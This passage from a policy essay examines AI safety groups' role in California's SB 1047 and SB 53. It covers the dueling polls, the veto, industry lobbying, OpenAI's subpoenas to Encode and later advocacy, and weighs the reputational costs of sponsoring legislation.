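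Sponsoring SB 1047 was less partisan than endorsing a presidential candidate. The bill's author was a Democrat, but so were Nancy Pelosi, who opposed it, and the governor who vetoed it, and polls found support among voters of both parties. The *Nature* result therefore probably overstates how much sponsoring such a bill would damage an organisation's standing with the general public. *Climate Advocacy and Activism by Scientists*, a review by Finnerty and colleagues, concluded that the effects of advocacy depend on who is advocating, how, to whom and in what political setting. None of these experiments tested sponsorship of a bill, or the reactions of legislators and AI companies, the audiences that matter most to an AI safety organisation. They also measured reactions to only one or two texts, whereas legislative staff deal with the same organisations for years and can learn whose technical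 claims are reliable.

Fei-Fei Li publicly opposed SB 1047, and Newsom named her to his new group of AI advisers on the day he vetoed it. This suggests that an expert can take sides on a bill without losing her standing with officials. But Newsom had just sided with her, so her appointment is little evidence of how officials treat experts who disagree with them.

### The polls on SB 1047

Polling on SB 1047 was also a small test of how an advocate can make its evidence believable. The Action Fund commissioned a poll in May 2024, and the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, commissioned another in August. In September, a supporter and a critic of AI regulation agreed on the wording of a third poll.

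| Who was behind the poll | Dates in 2024 | Likely California voters | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Action Fund | May 18–22 | 800 | 77% | not reported |
| California Chamber of Commerce | August 9–12 | 1,005 | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI and Dean Ball | September 13–14 | 1,018 | 62% | 25% |

The Action Fund's question in David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) described a proposal to make companies test their most powerful AI systems and add "reasonable safeguards" if those systems could cause catastrophes. This was a defensible summary of the bill's main aim, but the question included examples of the catastrophes and no arguments against the proposal.

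The Chamber's question was worse. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) contains the full wording, in which the Chamber said the law would require small start-ups to "potentially pay tens of millions of dollars in fines" if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats". The Chamber also warned that companies might leave California. It gave no argument in favour of the bill and did not mention that the bill was aimed at models costing more than $100 million to train. Wiener told The American Prospect that the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring."

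The third poll came from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation. AIPI (2024) had included arguments from both sides in a July poll, which found 59% support and 20% opposition, and its early August poll found 65% support. After critics objected to the earlier polling, AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, worked out new questions with Ball. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* gives the main question in full. The question listed the bill's requirements, then the opponents' worry that the bill would harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry, then the supporters' worry about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

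The result was close to AIPI's earlier ones, which made it harder to blame biased wording for the earlier results. Ball had every reason to object to a loaded question, and AIPI had risked an embarrassing result by using fairer wording. Working with Ball did not make AIPI neutral, but people who distrusted AIPI could believe this poll because they didn't have to rely on AIPI alone.

However, agreeing on the wording did not establish a single true level of support. When the same poll named prominent supporters and opponents and summarised their arguments, 48% sided with the supporters and 33% with the opponents. Many voters probably had no firm view of the bill and were reacting to what they had just read. Ball was also only one critic, and the Chamber had not agreed to the questions.

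The Action Fund could have tried something similar with its own evidence. Opponents had little reason to accept Calvin's estimate of compliance costs, because it came from a sponsor. They might have taken it more seriously if the Action Fund had first agreed with a critic on which costs to count and whom to ask. Such an agreement wouldn't have settled whether advanced AI was likely to cause a catastrophe, because the two sides would have struggled to agree on how to measure that.

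### Alternatives to sponsorship

An organisation can try to influence legislation without sponsoring it by publishing analysis. For SB 1047, CAIS could have compared ways of deciding which models to cover, such as computing power, training cost or measured abilities, and explained how developers might get around each. Legislators on both sides could have used this analysis, but they could also have ignored it, and a report is of limited use to a senator who needs replacement wording within days.

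Technical advice at a committee's written request fits that need better. The committee chooses the question, and if it publishes the request and the answer, everyone can see what the organisation contributed. This role is close to Pielke's science arbiter. But the organisation has to wait for the committee to ask, and the committee may not know enough to ask about the bill's biggest technical problem.

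An organisation can also testify without taking a side. Hendrycks testified in support of SB 1047, but a researcher could use the same two minutes to explain what current tests can and can't detect. This would probably change few votes, but it would put the technical facts on the record for the staff who write the next amendments.

An organisation could go further and adopt a policy of taking no position on any bill. This would suit a body that tests models, because both companies and regulators need to accept its results. The policy would be convincing only if the organisation adopted it before a controversy and applied it even to bills it liked. Gray Swan said it had no position on SB 1047 only after critics had attacked its co-founder's role in the campaign, so the statement did little to reassure them.

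Under such a policy, researchers could still point out that a bill's definition would miss the most dangerous models, or that a test it required didn't work, without saying how legislators should vote. In practice it would be hard to keep criticism separate from advocacy, because opponents would quote the criticism as a reason to reject the bill. The organisation also couldn't endorse a bill that it believed would prevent a disaster. People who founded a research group because they feared a disaster might find that harder to accept than losing some of their reputation for neutrality.

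## What followed the veto, and what lessons do the later bills support?

Governor Newsom explained his veto in a letter to the state Senate on September 29, 2024. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) calls the bill "well-intentioned" and does not mention its sponsors, Gray Swan, or any conflict of interest, so it does not show whether the Action Fund's involvement counted against the bill.

Newsom's best-known objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill held large models to strict standards even when people used them for basic tasks. He agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted evidence-based rules that could change with the technology.

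Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone really held the first objection. Opponents had spent months demanding that the bill leave small developers alone, and its supporters had gladly agreed. His doubt was a little too sweeping. In 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups argued that small developers could also build risky models, and said they had taken the same view of SB 1047.

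A better reason for doubt is that Newsom signed Wiener's next AI safety bill, SB 53, in September 2025. That bill has the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and puts its heaviest duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It did address his other objections, because it required much less of developers and drew on the advice of experts he had chosen. Those objections probably mattered more to him than the danger from small models.

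### The lobbying before the veto

A veto message gives only the reasons a governor is willing to state publicly. MPR News (2024) reported that Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI, and trade associations for Google and Meta lobbied against SB 1047. KQED reported that industry insiders lobbied the governor's office heavily during the month he had to decide. In the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024), Teri Olle, whose group co-sponsored the bill, blamed the "deep pocketed tech industry."

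The claims about particular donors have weaker support. Alexander relied partly on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, and put the investor Ron Conway first among the people Newsom owed favours. Conway had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021, and "apparently" lobbied against SB 1047. Alexander suspected something similar of the investors Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan, but admitted he didn't fully understand why Conway opposed the bill. Transformer's opinion piece *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* pointed out that Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of Newsom's, as a lobbyist.

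These accounts show that the bill's opponents had access to the governor, but not that the access changed his mind or that he had ever meant to sign. Still, even the bill's supporters attribute the defeat to the strength of the other side, not to anything about the Action Fund.

### What people concluded from the defeat

Dean Ball, the critic who had helped write the third poll, advised the safety movement to break SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protections or transparency rules. He bet that a serious effort on any one of them would produce something sensible. He also warned against an alliance with unions and campaigners against misinformation, many of whom, he thought, simply disliked AI. He had seen the start of such an alliance when Encode Justice recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA to support the bill.

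Ball was responding partly to Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Wiblin had asked whether people worried about AI catastrophes should join "a popular front" for a much bigger bill that would combine the contents of SB 1047 with rules on disinformation and protections for workers and actors.

Alexander thought the supporters had lost because their opponents had been "optimizing for political clout for decades" and his own side was new. He was also sceptical of Ball's advice, because Wiener had already weakened SB 1047 a good deal and the companies had fought it anyway. Alexander wanted Ball to show that some opponents would accept a slightly weaker bill.

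### How SB 53 became law

SB 53 began close to what Ball had recommended. When Wiener introduced it in February 2025, it was largely a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, some safety advocates were disappointed that it had no reporting or auditing rules. The Senate passed it 37–0.

In July Wiener added requirements that large developers publish safety protocols and report serious incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then added annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Amendments in early September removed the audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. *SB 53* (2025), the committee's analysis for a September 11 hearing, explains these changes as responses to the opposition's concerns.

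| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Those training models with over 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | Those training models with over 10^26 operations, with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Required, with reasonable safeguards against critical harm | Required, but developers choose their own standards |
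| Ability to shut down a model | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Annual, from 2026 | None |
| Release of unreasonably risky models | Banned | Not banned |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the training computation, rising to 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 would have capped the penalty for a first offence at $10 million for a model trained with $100 million of computing, ten times the limit in SB 53.

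In SB 53, Wiener kept the parts of SB 1047 that opponents minded least and gave up most of the others. He didn't split the bill into several new ones, but his approach was close enough to Ball's advice to count in its favour. Ball, who had just left a job as a White House AI adviser, put the chance that Newsom would sign SB 53 at about 75% in Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. The Chamber of Commerce, which had opposed SB 1047 outright, opposed SB 53 only "unless amended". Some opponents did soften when Wiener offered them less to oppose, which Alexander had doubted would happen, but it took a far weaker bill. Much of what remained was already company practice. Wiener said in a release on the California State Senate website that SB 53 would write into law voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

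Wiblin's broad alliance also formed, but without the big bill. The California Federation of Labor Unions, the service workers' union SEIU and several parents' groups registered support for SB 53 alongside the AI safety organisations, although the bill had no rules on job losses or disinformation. Unions and actors had also backed SB 1047, so a broad coalition was evidently not enough to get a bill signed. Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode (formerly Encode Justice), told 80,000 Hours in May 2026 that it was much easier to unite people with different aims against something. Her example was the effort to stop Congress overriding state AI laws, which brought together "family-first" conservatives, bereaved mothers and Nashville singers.

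Revanur's account also partly supports Alexander's point about political weight. She said industry lobbyists had longstanding relationships in Sacramento, and that the SB 1047 campaign had begun to give her side some of its own. She said the campaign had also built a working relationship with Wiener's office, familiarized legislators with the subject and caught Newsom's attention, and she thought SB 53 might not have passed in the same way without it. As a sponsor of both bills, she has an obvious reason to believe the first helped the second. But she also conceded that people in Sacramento had become more anxious about AI by 2025 because of new "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering.

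### The governor's experts

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, the most capable AI models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency about safety practices, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and independent evaluation of models. The following month, Wiener rewrote SB 53 based on the report.

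The report gave Newsom the expert backing he had said SB 1047 lacked. It would have been awkward for him to veto a bill that was based on his own panel's advice.

The final bill still departed from that advice in places. It dropped the audits, although the working group had stressed independent evaluation. It also used a revenue threshold, although the group had cautioned against judging developers by their size. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies quoted the warning about size when they opposed the bill, while Anthropic cited the same working group in its letter supporting SB 53. Both sides treated the report as an authority, whereas neither side in the SB 1047 fight had treated the other's evidence that way.

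The working group earned this standing despite its members' opinions and interests. Li had campaigned against the earlier bill, and Cuéllar later became Anthropic's head of global affairs, as the San Francisco Daily Journal's *Former Justice Cuéllar joins Anthropic as global affairs chief* (2026) reported more than a year after the group finished its work. But the group had a commission from the governor, leaders from three institutions and no duty to get a particular bill passed. A research nonprofit that wants this kind of influence could seek a place on such a panel or submit evidence to it, but only if a governor sets one up.

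### The new sponsors and the old staff

Two of SB 1047's three co-sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53. SB 53's third sponsor was a new organisation, the Secure AI Project. The Action Fund, SB 1047's other co-sponsor, did not sponsor SB 53, and neither it nor CAIS was among the supporters the Assembly committee listed in September 2025.

Several people from the Action Fund were still involved after the veto. That day, Nathan Calvin, speaking for the Action Fund in a California State Senate release, promised to keep "advocating fiercely for AI safety in California". By July 2025 he was doing so as Encode's general counsel (Encode, 2025). Brian McGrail, another policy lawyer, also moved from the Action Fund to Encode (Encode, *Brian McGrail*). Thomas Woodside, who had worked on SB 1047's amendments at the Action Fund, co-founded the Secure AI Project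 with Nick Beckstead. Beckstead had been policy lead at CAIS and a program officer at Open Philanthropy, one of CAIS's main funders, according to his *About Me* page.

Neither the committee's analyses nor Encode's announcement of the expanded bill explains the Action Fund's absence, so the absence is not evidence that the Action Fund regretted sponsoring SB 1047 or that Wiener thought it a liability.

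People who had learned to work on legislation at CAIS and the Action Fund were now doing so elsewhere, and CAIS's researchers were no longer associated with a bill. Two other research groups, Redwood Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, registered as supporters of SB 53 without sponsoring it.

SB 53's success can't be credited to the Action Fund's absence, because too much else had changed. The bill was far narrower than SB 1047, and the governor's experts had recommended most of its contents. Anthropic wrote to support it, contrasting its disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The legislature had also passed SB 1047 comfortably with the Action Fund as a sponsor, so only the governor had to be persuaded, and he had never publicly complained about the sponsors.

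The evidence that sponsorship affects what a bill contains is somewhat better. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that co-sponsors were "in the room" for many of the negotiations on both bills. She said Encode's bargaining was the main reason SB 53 covered models that companies use internally before, or instead of, releasing them. Industry wanted that part removed. The committee's analyses broadly fit her account. In July the bill required developers to publish their assessments of the risks from internal use, but by September it only required them to send the state confidential summaries. The provision survived in this weaker form, and the Chamber of Commerce was still objecting to it days before the final vote. But the analyses don't record who saved it, and Encode has an incentive to claim credit.

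### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, while SB 53 was still under negotiation, a sheriff's deputy served Calvin at home at dinnertime with a subpoena from OpenAI. Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*, reported two subpoenas, one addressed to Calvin himself and the other to Encode, which had three full-time employees.

The subpoenas were part of OpenAI's lawsuit with Elon Musk over the company's nonprofit mission and governance. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) quoted OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, as saying that the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with OpenAI's commercial competitors. Kwon said that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding and that subpoenas were a normal part of litigation. In The Decoder, he also said that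 OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only submitted comments on making it fit with other standards.

Calvin replied that the lawsuit was a pretext for intimidating critics. In a post quoted in *OpenAI #15*, on the blog thezvi, he wrote that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it. He said he might have believed that questions about Musk were asked in good faith, but OpenAI had also asked for his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. According to Goldman, OpenAI wanted all his private communications about SB 53. Encode objected and handed over nothing, and in October Calvin said OpenAI had not responded since.

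Encode's brief gave OpenAI an understandable reason to ask about Musk. It is harder to see why the company needed Calvin's messages about a state bill, unless it suspected that Musk was also behind the bill. It had offered little evidence for that. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

But not all the nonprofits that received subpoenas had sponsored SB 53. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) counted at least seven recipients, all of them critical of the company. One was the Midas Project, which supported SB 53 but did not sponsor it. Its founder said OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of everyone the group had talked to about the company's restructuring. A research organisation that criticised OpenAI in public might have received a subpoena even if it had not worked on any legislation.

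Sponsorship did affect how Encode responded. Calvin told Goldman that he waited until Newsom had signed SB 53 before speaking out, because he didn't want the story to become a fight between Encode and OpenAI. That was sensible for a lobbyist, but a research organisation that withheld what it knew about a company to help a bill pass would be doing what its critics feared.

The damage to relations with OpenAI does not seem to have lasted. Revanur said in 2026 that they had improved quite a bit, and that she had deliberately kept her public statements about the subpoenas mild so that Encode and OpenAI could work together later. By then OpenAI had backed an Illinois bill requiring third-party audits, the provision Encode had lost in California, and the Illinois legislature had passed it. Revanur attributed this partly to outside pressure and partly to OpenAI's own employees. A safety researcher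 who lost access to unreleased models might find it harder to regain.

### Advocacy in 2026

The Action Fund stayed active in politics after the veto. Its *Action Fund Team* page lists Varun Krovi, a former chief of staff on Capitol Hill, as executive director. On September 16, 2026, the Action Fund joined 19 other organisations, including Encode and the Secure AI Project, in a letter to US Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories asked for binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and a federal law that would leave states free to go further.

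The Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, has gone further into politics by endorsing Tom Steyer, a Democrat, for governor of California in 2026. In the campaign's announcement, Beckstead said that Steyer was the only candidate with an explicit AI policy plan. Endorsing a candidate may bring the political weight that Alexander thought his side lacked, but it is also much closer than sponsoring a bill to the kind of partisanship that reduced Trump supporters' trust in *Nature*.

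FAR.AI, a group that does technical safety research, signed the Senate letter in its own name rather than through a separate lobbying organisation. The letter stated that the companies whose models such groups study "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". FAR.AI thus took a public side, but committed itself to much less than a sponsor would. It endorsed a short list of principles, and would be free to criticise a bad bill that Congress based on them.
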